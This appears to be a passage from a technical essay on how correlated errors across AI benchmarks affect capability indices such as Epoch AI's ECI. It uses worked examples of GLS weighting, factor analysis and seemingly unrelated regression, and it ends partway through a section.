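# Modelling correlated benchmark errors when few AI models have been tested

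## How capability is estimated from benchmark scores

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as chemistry exam questions or bugs to repair in real software, with a rule for scoring them. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. One benchmark covers only a small part of what people mean by capability. Most benchmarks also saturate within months or a few years, as Ho, Denain and colleagues noted in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The best models then score near the maximum, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers who want to compare models across years therefore combine scores from many benchmarks into one estimate, using methods that psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams.

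Pooling works best when each benchmark provides independent evidence, but often it does not. A model that does better than expected on one coding benchmark will probably do better than expected on another. An analyst who knew exactly how these deviations were correlated could weight the scores accordingly and estimate capability more precisely. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the correlations from the same scores, often using only a handful of models that were tested on both benchmarks. Poorly estimated correlations can make the capability estimate less accurate than ignoring the correlations would.

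### The table of scores and the measurement equation

The data form a table with $n$ models in rows and $p$ benchmarks in columns. Most cells are empty because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with scores in 1,324 of the 6,802 cells, or a little under a fifth. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses a larger table that also has rows for human test-takers and for each thinking-effort setting of a model. Only 6% of its cells are filled, with about six scores per row. The gaps are also not random, since the lab's table has eight old question-answering benchmarks with no scores for any frontier model.

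The simplest way to connect scores with capability is a straight line for each benchmark:

$$y_{mb} = a_b + \lambda_b\,\theta_m + e_{mb}$$

Here $y_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, and $\theta_m$ is the model's capability, which nobody observes directly. The intercept $a_b$ is the expected score at zero capability. The loading $\lambda_b$ is the number of points the expected score rises per unit of capability. The error $e_{mb}$ is the difference between the actual score and the expected score. "Error" is a slightly misleading name because the term includes not only luck with the questions but also real ability at that type of task beyond the model's general capability.

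This example uses two benchmarks, A and B, and four models whose capabilities are assumed to be known. Benchmark A has an intercept of 30 and a loading of 10, and benchmark B has an intercept of 20 and a loading of 5.

| Model | Capability θ | Expected on A | Score on A | Error on A | Expected on B | Score on B | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 30 | 36 | +6 | 20 | 21 | +1 |
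| X | 1 | 40 | 42 | +2 | 25 | 28 | +3 |
| Y | 2 | 50 | 44 | −6 | 30 | 29 | −1 |
| Z | 3 | 60 | 58 | −2 | 35 | 32 | −3 |

The variance of the errors on a benchmark is the average of their squares, with no mean to subtract because the errors here average zero. It is (36 + 4 + 36 + 4)/4 = 20 for A and 5 for B. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives a typical size of error in score points, about 4.5 for A and 2.2 for B. The covariance measures whether the two errors move together and is the average of their products, (6 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 6. It is positive because every model that scores higher than expected on A also does so on B. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and here is 6/√(20 × 5) = 0.6.

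These numbers fit into a small square table, the error covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 6 \\ 6 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variances are on the diagonal of the matrix, and the covariance fills both off-diagonal entries because the covariance of A with B is the same as that of B with A.

### Two meanings of "joint"

People use "joint fit" to mean two things, so those arguing about whether a joint fit is a good idea can easily be talking about different things.

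A joint fit can mean one that estimates the benchmark loadings and the models' capabilities at the same time. Capability is unobserved, so estimating either one requires the other. The alternative is to determine the benchmark parameters first and then compute capabilities from them.

The other meaning concerns $\Sigma$. A full-covariance fit estimates every entry of $\Sigma$, including how errors on different benchmarks move together, and weights the scores accordingly. A diagonal fit gives each benchmark its own error variance and sets all other entries to zero. Scores on A and B can still be correlated under a diagonal fit, because both rise with $\theta$. The fit assumes that, once capability is accounted for, knowing the error on A doesn't help predict the error on B.

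An analyst can estimate everything at once and still treat the errors as independent, as the best-known capability index for AI models does.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its formula replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve, because a score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%:

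$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If $q$ is the expected score, then $\log\frac{q}{1-q} = -\alpha_b D_b + \alpha_b C_m$. Like the measurement equation, this is linear in capability, with loading $\alpha_b$ and intercept $-\alpha_b D_b$.

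Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty to show the effect of the slope. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% as a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but its scores level off sooner above and below that difficulty.

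**The 2025 version** used least squares. Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a mild penalty on large parameter values. They left out models with three scores or fewer. They fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at slope 1 and difficulty 0 to set the scale and zero point, because doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes leaves every prediction unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty.

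All of this happens in one fit, so the 2025 index is joint in the first sense. It treats errors even more simply than a diagonal fit does. Plain least squares counts every squared gap equally, which is right if all benchmarks have the same error variance and no errors are correlated. Ho and colleagues pointed out that, as a result, splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them as separate columns roughly doubles its weight without adding any new data.

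The Bayesian version followed in November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) explained that the change would give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparison between models. Ho and colleagues had made the earlier error bars by shifting one model's capability until the fit got 5% worse, but a 5% worse fit doesn't correspond to any particular probability. A Bayesian fit instead produces a distribution of plausible values for each unknown. The index reports the mean of each model's distribution, with an interval that holds the middle 90%.

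The new version keeps the S-curve and changes the description of the errors. Scores follow a beta distribution, a family of distributions confined to the range from 0 to 1, and each benchmark has its own noise level $\sigma_b$. Around an expected score $\mu$ the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

which equals $\sigma_b$ at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards the ends. A benchmark with a noise level of 10 percentage points at the midpoint has one of 6 points where the expected score is 90%. (The beta distribution has a cost of its own. It cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips them to 0.001 and 0.999, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on that choice.)

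The Bayesian index, the ECI of November 2026, has a capability for each model; a difficulty, a slope and a noise level for each benchmark; and three further parameters that describe how slopes and noise levels vary across benchmarks. The sampling software estimates all of them jointly. None of them is a correlation between errors on different benchmarks, so the index treats those errors as uncorrelated, with a diagonal covariance matrix.

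Epoch AI notes that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated, and runs a short pilot to estimate those correlations. These are correlations between the unknowns. For example, if the benchmarks were all a bit harder than estimated, the models would all be a bit more capable. Knowing the correlations makes the sampler faster without changing the results. They don't indicate whether a model with a surprising score on one coding benchmark will have a surprising score on another.

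Separate noise levels partly fix the problem with split benchmarks. Each half has fewer questions, so its scores are noisier, and the Bayesian version can give noisier columns less weight. But a model that is especially good at that type of task does better on both halves, and a diagonal fit, which treats the errors in the two halves as independent, still counts that advantage twice.

### Counting the parameters

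Estimating the correlations as well would require many more parameters. With 38 benchmarks, a diagonal fit needs 38 error variances. A full error covariance matrix adds one covariance for each of the 38 × 37/2 = 703 pairs of benchmarks, for a total of 741 parameters. For $p$ benchmarks, the total is $p(p+1)/2$, which grows with the square of the number of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks in the index, and those three additions raise the total from 741 to 861.

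The 2025 data contain 1,324 scores. The S-curves alone have 253 free parameters (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus two that are fixed to set the scale). Adding 38 variances raises the total to 291. Adding a full covariance matrix instead raises it to 994, which leaves about four scores for every three parameters.

Even that overstates the evidence, because a score helps to estimate a covariance only if the same model also has a score on the other benchmark of the pair. If the 1,324 scores were spread at random across the table, two benchmarks would share about seven models on average. In real tables the overlap is less even. Popular benchmarks from the same period share many models, while a retired question-answering test and a new agent benchmark may share none, in which case the scores contain no direct evidence about how the two benchmarks' errors are correlated.

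### Three things to want from the estimate

Whether those extra parameters are worth including depends on the analyst's goal, which may be to estimate one model's capability, to estimate a trend across many models, or to report error bars that reflect the actual uncertainty.

News reports give a single model's capability, such as the record 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Each benchmark provides an estimate of that capability, whose precision depends on the benchmark's noise and on where the model sits on the curve relating score to capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates this precision for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by dividing the noise in the score by the steepness of the curve at that point. A score of 50% translates into an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% translates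 into 176 ± 4 because the curve is nearly flat there. The essay assumes constant noise but warns that this fits badly near the ends of the curve. If the noise shrank there, as it does in the Bayesian index, the error bar would widen by a factor of about 2.3 between those two scores instead of 5.3. Under either assumption, the overall capability estimate is a weighted combination of the estimates from each benchmark, and error correlations matter only to the extent that they change the best weights.

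For benchmarks A and B, subtracting the intercept from each score and dividing by the loading gives an estimate of capability. The error variance of this estimate is 20/10² = 0.2 for A and 5/5² = 0.2 for B. Because these variances are equal, the best combined estimate is the average of the two, whatever the correlation between their errors. If the variances differed, the best weights would depend on the correlation.

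Analysts also use capability estimates to measure trends. Epoch AI finds that the ECI of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) came out, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Models scatter around such a trend line because the capability estimates contain errors and because models released at the same time really do differ in capability. Better weighting of benchmarks can reduce only the errors. Suppose the real differences have a variance of 0.64 and the estimation errors have a variance of 0.16. Cutting the error variance by a quarter, to 0.12, lowers the total from 0.80 to 0.76, which reduces the variance of the slope by only 5%.

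Ignoring correlations between benchmark errors distorts error bars most directly. In the four-model example, averaging the two readings for each model gives estimates that are 0.4 too high for W and X and 0.4 too low for Y and Z, so the error in the average has a true standard deviation of 0.4. An analyst who treats the errors as independent computes √(0.2/2), about 0.32. If the errors follow a bell curve, an interval labelled 90% and based on that figure contains the true capability only about 81% of the time, even though the estimate at its centre is the best one available.

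Checking scores one at a time would not reveal correlated errors. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tested its own statistical model, which also has a separate noise level for each benchmark, by checking where each observed score fell within its predicted range. The ranges were somewhat too wide. But even when the range for every individual score is wide enough, an AI model's errors can still tend in the same direction across all its benchmarks, and the capability estimate uses all of those scores together.

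## Why errors on different benchmarks are correlated

Scores on almost any two AI benchmarks are strongly correlated, because newer and larger models do better at nearly everything. That says little about whether the errors are correlated. If errors are unrelated to capability, the covariance between scores on benchmarks $a$ and $b$ has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(y_a, y_b) = \lambda_a\lambda_b\,\text{Var}(\theta) + \Sigma_{ab}$$

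The first part comes from capability and grows with the spread of capability among the tested models. The second part is the error covariance. For benchmarks A and B from the earlier example, with loadings of 10 and 5 and error variances of 20 and 5, the correlation between scores in a large population of models would be:

| Standard deviation of capability | Errors correlated at −0.6 | Errors uncorrelated | Errors correlated at +0.6 |
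|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In the bottom row, the models differ so much in capability that the error correlation hardly affects the score correlation. A score correlation of 0.95 is therefore compatible with almost any error correlation in $\Sigma$.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare only how two benchmarks order the models, for pairs among 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. (The summary on Epoch AI's page assigns the medians this way, but the analysis notes there swap them and count 15 benchmarks.) Much of this correlation comes from differences in the models' capability. One of the benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and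 almost any test would put those two in the same order.

The gap between the two medians is more informative about errors than either median alone. If all the benchmarks measure capability equally well and errors in different categories are uncorrelated, capability accounts for 68% of the variance of each score and error for 32%. A correlation of 0.79 within a category then implies that the errors there have a correlation of (0.79 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.34. This is a rough guess, because some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, and those models aren't a random sample. Two benchmarks that ranked five models in unrelated orders would still have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

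### What makes errors move together

The most obvious cause is a specific skill that some benchmarks require and others don't. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) compared language models' scores on 19 subtasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Two subtasks that both require looking up the properties of listed objects had a rank correlation of 0.93, while a subtask about sports and one about working out who is lying had a correlation of only 0.11. Capability contributes to both correlations but can't easily explain the difference between them.

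If $s_m$ is model $m$'s level of the narrower skill beyond what its capability predicts, and $\gamma_b$ is the skill's effect on benchmark $b$, then the skill adds $\gamma_a\gamma_b\text{Var}(s)$ to the covariance between errors on benchmarks $a$ and $b$. This term is negative when the skill helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other.

Labs produce both positive and negative correlations by choosing what to train for. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. This method finds a series of uncorrelated weighted sums of benchmark scores, each capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks that contributed most to it. The second was only borderline significant when compared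 with components from random data of the same shape. It had positive weights on benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or completes office tasks, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI's analysis included models with at least eight scores on benchmarks created since 2023, but the post doesn't give the number of models that qualified. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models. These imputed scores have no independent error, so they can make the data look more orderly than they are. They may also make labs look more different from one another, since the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models.

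Epoch AI later made a comparison without that imputation, re-estimating each model's capability from only the maths or only the software benchmarks while keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index (described in *Domain-specific ECI*). In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude did better on software and worse on maths than their general index predicted. The maths gap was larger for earlier models but within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. An error correlation that comes from a lab's priorities can therefore fade when those priorities change.

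Question formats and test harnesses (the software that gives a model questions and marks its answers) can also cause correlated errors. All of Kearns's subtasks were multiple-choice, and the harness counted the letter the model rated most probable as its answer. A model that knows the answers but is bad at matching them to letters loses points on every subtask. An effect like this appears as a correlation between errors if it affects only the multiple-choice benchmarks in a table, but is indistinguishable from capability if it affects all the benchmarks.

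Leaked test questions have a similar effect. A model trained on web pages that contain the answers to several old benchmarks will score too high on all of them. The correlation depends on differences in exposure between models, though. If every model had seen the same answers and benefited equally, the benchmarks would be easier, and the intercepts would absorb the change.

Errors on near-duplicate benchmarks are correlated for several of these reasons at once. For instance, MMLU-Pro is a harder revision of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the two cover similar subjects in a similar format. An analyst can merge such benchmarks or model what they share.

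### Luck with the questions

Much of what people usually call benchmark noise comes from chance in which questions were chosen, but this alone doesn't make errors on different benchmarks correlated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "data noise" from "prediction noise", which arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

If a benchmark's questions happen to be hard, every model scores lower and the intercept absorbs the shift. The remaining error from the choice of questions is specific to each model, which may know the answers to more of these 250 questions than it would to another 250 of the same kind. This error is independent between benchmarks whose questions are drawn separately. Prediction noise is also independent if the runs are separate.

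Shared questions change this. Suppose two benchmarks have $N_a$ and $N_b$ equally noisy questions, $k$ of them in common, and the same answers count towards both scores. The correlation between the two amounts of luck is then

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{N_a N_b}}$$

If two 500-question benchmarks shared 100 questions, their errors due to luck would have a correlation of 0.2. When benchmarks share no questions, luck increases the error variances but not the covariances, which moves the error correlation towards zero. This effect is strongest on short benchmarks. A model that gets half of 250 questions right has a standard deviation from luck of about 3.2 percentage points.

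### What remains after removing capability

To measure error correlations directly, researchers have to subtract the effect of capability from the scores, and the result depends heavily on what they subtract. Kearns used 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, after dropping 181 with incomplete results. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predictable from the model's size (its number of parameters).

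It would be a mistake to read 0.48 as an error correlation. Size is a poor substitute for capability, and it explained only between 12% and 52% of the variance in each subtask. If capability alone produces a correlation $r$ between scores, and size explains a share $R^2$ of each score by way of capability, the correlation left after removing size is

$$\frac{r - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

With $r$ = 0.64 and $R^2$ = 0.32, the midpoint of Kearns's range, completely uncorrelated errors would have left a correlation of 0.47, about the same as the average of 0.48 that Kearns found. Some of the 0.48 may well come from correlated errors, but the average gives no reason to think so.

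Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the effect of release date instead, using 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. The average correlation afterwards was 0.71, again close to what capability alone would leave, about 0.69 by the same formula. Krakauer also tried removing the first principal component, and the average correlation became −0.24.

That negative number is mostly an artifact of the calculation. An estimate of capability made from five scores falls in the middle of them, so a model that scores above the estimate on some benchmarks must score below it on others. For $p$ equally weighted benchmarks with equal error variances, the leftover errors sum to zero and have an average correlation of $-1/(p-1)$, even if the true errors are independent. This is −0.25 for five benchmarks but only about −0.03 for 38. The same formula is Yen's rule of thumb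 for questionnaires, which *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography* applied to a survey of chiropractors.

Some pairs of benchmarks in Krakauer's data had leftover correlations far from −0.25, such as +0.59 for competition maths and graduate-level science, and −0.80 for grade-school arithmetic and graduate-level science. These correlations suggest real groups of skills, but they aren't stable. The correlation between competition maths and graduate-level science was +0.92 among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and +0.13 among those released in the following six months. Neither period had more than eight models, so it's hard to know how much of the drop is real.

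Factor analysis is a better tool for this question because the analyst can first fit a model with uncorrelated errors, then test whether particular pairs of errors need a correlation. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) applied factor analysis to both versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard, each with six benchmarks. It measured misfit with the RMSEA, for which values below 0.05 count as good and values of 0.08 or more count as poor.

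| Data | Models | Misfit with independent errors | Correlations added | Misfit afterwards | Range of added correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3,792 | 0.304 | 2 | 0.209 | −0.56 to +0.40 |
| Version 2, raw scores | 1,543 | 0.134 | 5 | 0.057 | −0.21 to +0.22 |
| Version 2, corrected for guessing | 1,543 | 0.092 | 4 | 0.052 | −0.11 to +0.23 |

For version 2, a few of the 15 possible correlations were enough for an acceptable fit, and most were small. For version 1, the fit stayed poor, and adding a third correlation produced a negative error variance, which is impossible. The single factor in version 1 was almost identical to one benchmark, a set of grade-school science questions with a loading of 0.997 out of 1. The "error" on any other benchmark was therefore roughly the part of its score that the science score did not predict.

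The specific correlations deserve less trust than the overall finding that assuming independent errors gives a poor fit. Federiakin repeatedly added the correlation expected to improve the fit most, then refitted. That procedure tends to select pairs whose correlation is overestimated. Correcting for guessing also changed which pairs were selected, and only two appeared both before and after the correction. In one of these, models that were unusually good at following formatting instructions were unusually bad at reasoning through long stories, perhaps because some developers tune for short, compliant answers.

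Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions and tried six arrangements of general and benchmark-specific skills. Under all six, some questions were more strongly related than the skills could explain, and these remaining relationships only partly followed the boundaries between benchmarks. Kearns, Hardy and colleagues, and Federiakin (in the second analysis) all used version 2 of the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their results are not independent. The leaderboard contains only open models and mostly multiple-choice tests, and its error correlations may differ from those among frontier models on agent benchmarks.

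### Models from one lab are not independent

Even thousands of models may provide limited evidence about error correlations, because many are near copies of each other. Hardy and colleagues pointed out that numerous leaderboard entries are further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, a problem they call pseudo-replication. If a base model is unusually good at maths and bad at following instructions, fifty models derived from it may repeat the pattern without adding much evidence that the two errors are related in general.

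*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models of one architecture that came from six separate training runs. Grouping models by company can miss such links. For example, the paper reports that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2.

Separately trained models from one lab also resemble each other, since they tend to share data and training priorities. *LLM DNA* (2025) inferred a family tree of 305 models from their behaviour, and the tree groups members of series such as Qwen3 and Llama 3 together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% by chance. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing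 a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more often even when they came from different companies. These similarities are between models, which are the rows of the score table, while $\Sigma$ describes the columns. They matter here because similar rows contain less information about $\Sigma$.

A simple formula gives the size of the loss. Suppose $n$ models come from labs with $m$ models each, the errors follow a bell curve, and two models from the same lab have errors correlated at $r$ on every benchmark. For estimating an entry of $\Sigma$, the models are worth only

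$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r^2}$$

independent ones. Twenty models from four labs, with $r$ = 0.7, are worth about seven. For estimating an average, such as a benchmark's intercept, $r$ replaces $r^2$ and the twenty are worth about five.

The contrast between Claude and OpenAI models in Epoch AI's second component has the same weakness. The ten models at its two ends reflect the choices of two companies, and three of the ten are versions of GPT-4o. When there are very few independent groups of models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating comparisons as descriptions of the models tested. An error correlation estimated mainly from two labs' models may be accurate for those models but give the wrong weights for a third lab's next release.

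## What is gained when the error correlations are known

An analyst who knows the loadings, the intercepts and the whole error covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has no estimation error in them. Real analysts are never in this position, but it shows the largest average gain that modelling the correlations can bring, which is zero in some common situations.

### Weighting one model's scores

With $\Sigma$ known, the best estimate of one model's capability and the variance of that estimate are

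$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda'\Sigma^{-1}(y-a)}{\lambda'\Sigma^{-1}\lambda}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\lambda'\Sigma^{-1}\lambda}$$

Here $y$ is the column of the model's scores, $a$ is the column of intercepts and $\lambda$ is the column of loadings. $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma$, the matrix that undoes multiplication by $\Sigma$. The prime turns a column into a row, so $\lambda'\Sigma^{-1}\lambda$ is a single number.

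The weights on the scores are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\lambda$. If the errors are independent, $\Sigma^{-1}$ is diagonal, so each score's weight is proportional to its loading divided by its error variance. If the errors are correlated, the weight on one score also depends on the errors in the others. Dividing by $\lambda'\Sigma^{-1}\lambda$ scales the weights so that one extra unit of capability raises the estimate by one unit on average.

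Statisticians call this generalized least squares (GLS), and psychologists know the same formula as the Bartlett factor score. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates in partially linear double machine learning* (Song and Hong, 2026) writes the Bartlett score as the true value plus an error unrelated to it. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) notes that the Bartlett score has the smallest variance of any weighted sum of benchmark scores that is right on average. Accepting a little bias can reduce the variance further.

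For example, take two benchmarks with loadings of 1, one precise (error standard deviation 1) and one noisy (error standard deviation 2). Their errors have a correlation of 0.6, so the covariance is 0.6 × 1 × 2 = 1.2:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{2.56}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1.2 \\ -1.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A diagonal fit treats the covariance of 1.2 as zero. It weights the benchmarks by their inverse variances, 1 and ¼, which scale to 0.8 and 0.2. The variance of its estimate is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.184. For GLS, the rows of $\Sigma^{-1}$ sum to 2.8/2.56 and −0.2/2.56, which scale to weights of about 1.08 and −0.08. The variance of the GLS estimate is 2.56/2.6, or about 0.985.

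The efficiency gain $G$ is the variance of the diagonal estimate divided by the variance of the GLS estimate, here 1.184/0.985, or about 1.20. The typical error of the diagonal estimate is therefore about 10% larger than that of the GLS estimate. Dropping the noisy benchmark gives a variance of exactly 1, which achieves more than nine-tenths of the reduction in variance without a negative weight.

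For any two benchmarks with equal loadings, error correlation $\rho$ and a ratio $z$ between their error standard deviations,

$$G = \frac{1-k^2\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad k = \frac{2z}{1+z^2}$$

| Ratio of error standard deviations | G at ρ = 0.3 | G at ρ = 0.6 | G at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 3.73 |

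Negative correlations give the same gains as positive ones. Large gains need both a strong correlation and very unequal benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.34, the rough guess from Epoch AI's data for two benchmarks in the same category, $G$ is only 1.05 even when one benchmark's error standard deviation is twice the other's.

### The negative weight

A weight of −0.08 on the noisy benchmark means that a higher score on it lowers a model's capability estimate. The weight is negative because, when the precise benchmark overstates capability by one point, the noisy one overstates it by 1.2 points on average. If the noisy score is higher, the most likely explanation is therefore that both scores are too high, the noisy one more so. With scores of 2 on the precise benchmark and 3 on the noisy one, and intercepts of zero, GLS estimates a capability of 1.92, which is below both scores. The diagonal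 fit gives 2.2.

*On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (Nisius, 2014) shows that the weight on the noisier of two measurements turns negative once $\rho$ exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here. Nisius also derives how fast the weight changes with the correlation. In this example, raising $\rho$ by 0.1 lowers the weight by about 0.09, more than the size of the weight itself. An analyst who was slightly wrong about the correlation could easily get the sign of the weight wrong.

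The next table shows what happens when the true correlation is 0.6 but the analyst assumes something else.

| Correlation assumed | Weight on noisy benchmark | Variance the analyst reports | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.08 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.54 | 1.62 |

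Overestimating the correlation is worse than underestimating it. An analyst who assumes a correlation of 0.9 gets a much less accurate estimate than one who ignores the correlation, and reports a variance only a third of the true variance.

Particle physicists have met this problem when combining results from different experiments. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, give an example with measurements of 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8 and a correlation of 0.875. The weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and the combined result is 98 ± 3.16. They prove that negative weights always indicate a range in which assuming a higher correlation makes the reported error smaller, so assuming the highest plausible correlation is then incautious.

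### Seemingly unrelated regression

Analysts who study trends often skip capability and relate each benchmark's scores directly to something they can observe, such as a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). With one such predictor $x_m$, the equation for benchmark $b$ is

$$y_{mb} = \beta_{0b} + \beta_{1b}x_m + e_{mb}$$

The error here includes real differences in capability between models released on the same day, so errors on different benchmarks will usually be more strongly correlated than if they were measured relative to capability.

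The economist Arnold Zellner proposed a way to use such correlations in 1962. The method is called seemingly unrelated regression (SUR), because the equations have separate coefficients and only their errors connect them. It has three steps:

1. Fit each benchmark's regression separately by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared residuals (the gaps between actual and fitted scores).
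2. For each pair of benchmarks, multiply the two residuals of each model and average the products over models. These averages form the estimated error covariance matrix.
3. Fit all the regressions again as one system, using the inverse of that matrix as weights.

Writing $r_{mb}$ for a residual and $\omega_{bc}$ for an entry of the inverse matrix, the third step chooses the coefficients that minimise

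$$\sum_b\sum_c \omega_{bc}\sum_m r_{mb}\,r_{mc}$$

An analyst who knew $\Sigma$ would go straight to this step. Otherwise, the analyst can repeat the second and third steps until the coefficients converge. Dufour (2008) notes in *Seemingly unrelated regressions* that this is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

The econometrics textbook chapter *Systems of Regression Equations* applies the method to economic output in nine regions of the United States and gets standard errors about half as large as those from separate regressions. The real gain may be smaller, because the calculation relies on a 9 × 9 error covariance matrix estimated from only 17 years of data.

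### Identical predictors leave nothing to gain

If every benchmark has scores for the same models, and every regression uses the same predictors, SUR returns exactly the coefficients of the separate regressions. This holds for any invertible error covariance matrix, whether it is the true one, a poor estimate or an invented one.

The proof is short. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients for benchmark $c$ so that its residuals sum to zero and have no remaining linear relationship with the predictor:

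$$\sum_m r_{mc} = 0, \qquad \sum_m x_m r_{mc} = 0$$

Setting the derivatives of the SUR criterion to zero gives, for each benchmark $b$,

$$\sum_c \omega_{bc}\sum_m r_{mc} = 0, \qquad \sum_c \omega_{bc}\sum_m x_m r_{mc} = 0$$

At the separate least-squares coefficients, every inner sum is zero, so these equations hold whatever the weights $\omega_{bc}$ are. The minimum is unique as long as the predictor varies across models, so SUR gives the same coefficients. Adding predictors only adds equations of the same kind. Dufour gives the proof in matrix form, where the error covariance cancels.

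When a complete table of scores is regressed on release date, the estimated trends are the same whether the analyst knows $\Sigma$ exactly, estimates it badly or ignores the correlations. *Estimation of High-Dimensional Seemingly Unrelated Regression Models* (Tan, Chiong and Moon, 2018) excludes this case by assumption because its method cannot improve the estimates there.

The result also applies to loadings. *High-Dimensional Covariance Matrix Estimation in Approximate Factor Models* (Fan, Liao and Mincheva, 2011) points out that SUR with common predictors is the same as a factor model whose factors are observed. If capability were observed, it would be the common predictor in every benchmark's measurement equation, and its coefficients would be the loadings. With complete scores, knowing the error correlations would not improve the estimated loadings. It can improve only the estimates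 of capability made from those loadings.

The correlations still matter for comparing trends. If benchmarks A and B from the four-model example (error variances 20 and 5, covariance 6) had those errors around a trend in release date, the variance of the difference between their slopes would be proportional to 20 + 5 − 2 × 6 = 13. Treating the errors as independent would give 25. This calculation requires the covariance but not the inverse of the matrix, and accounting for the correlation doesn't change the slopes.

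### Other cases without a gain

If the errors are uncorrelated, the true $\Sigma$ is diagonal and GLS is the diagonal fit.

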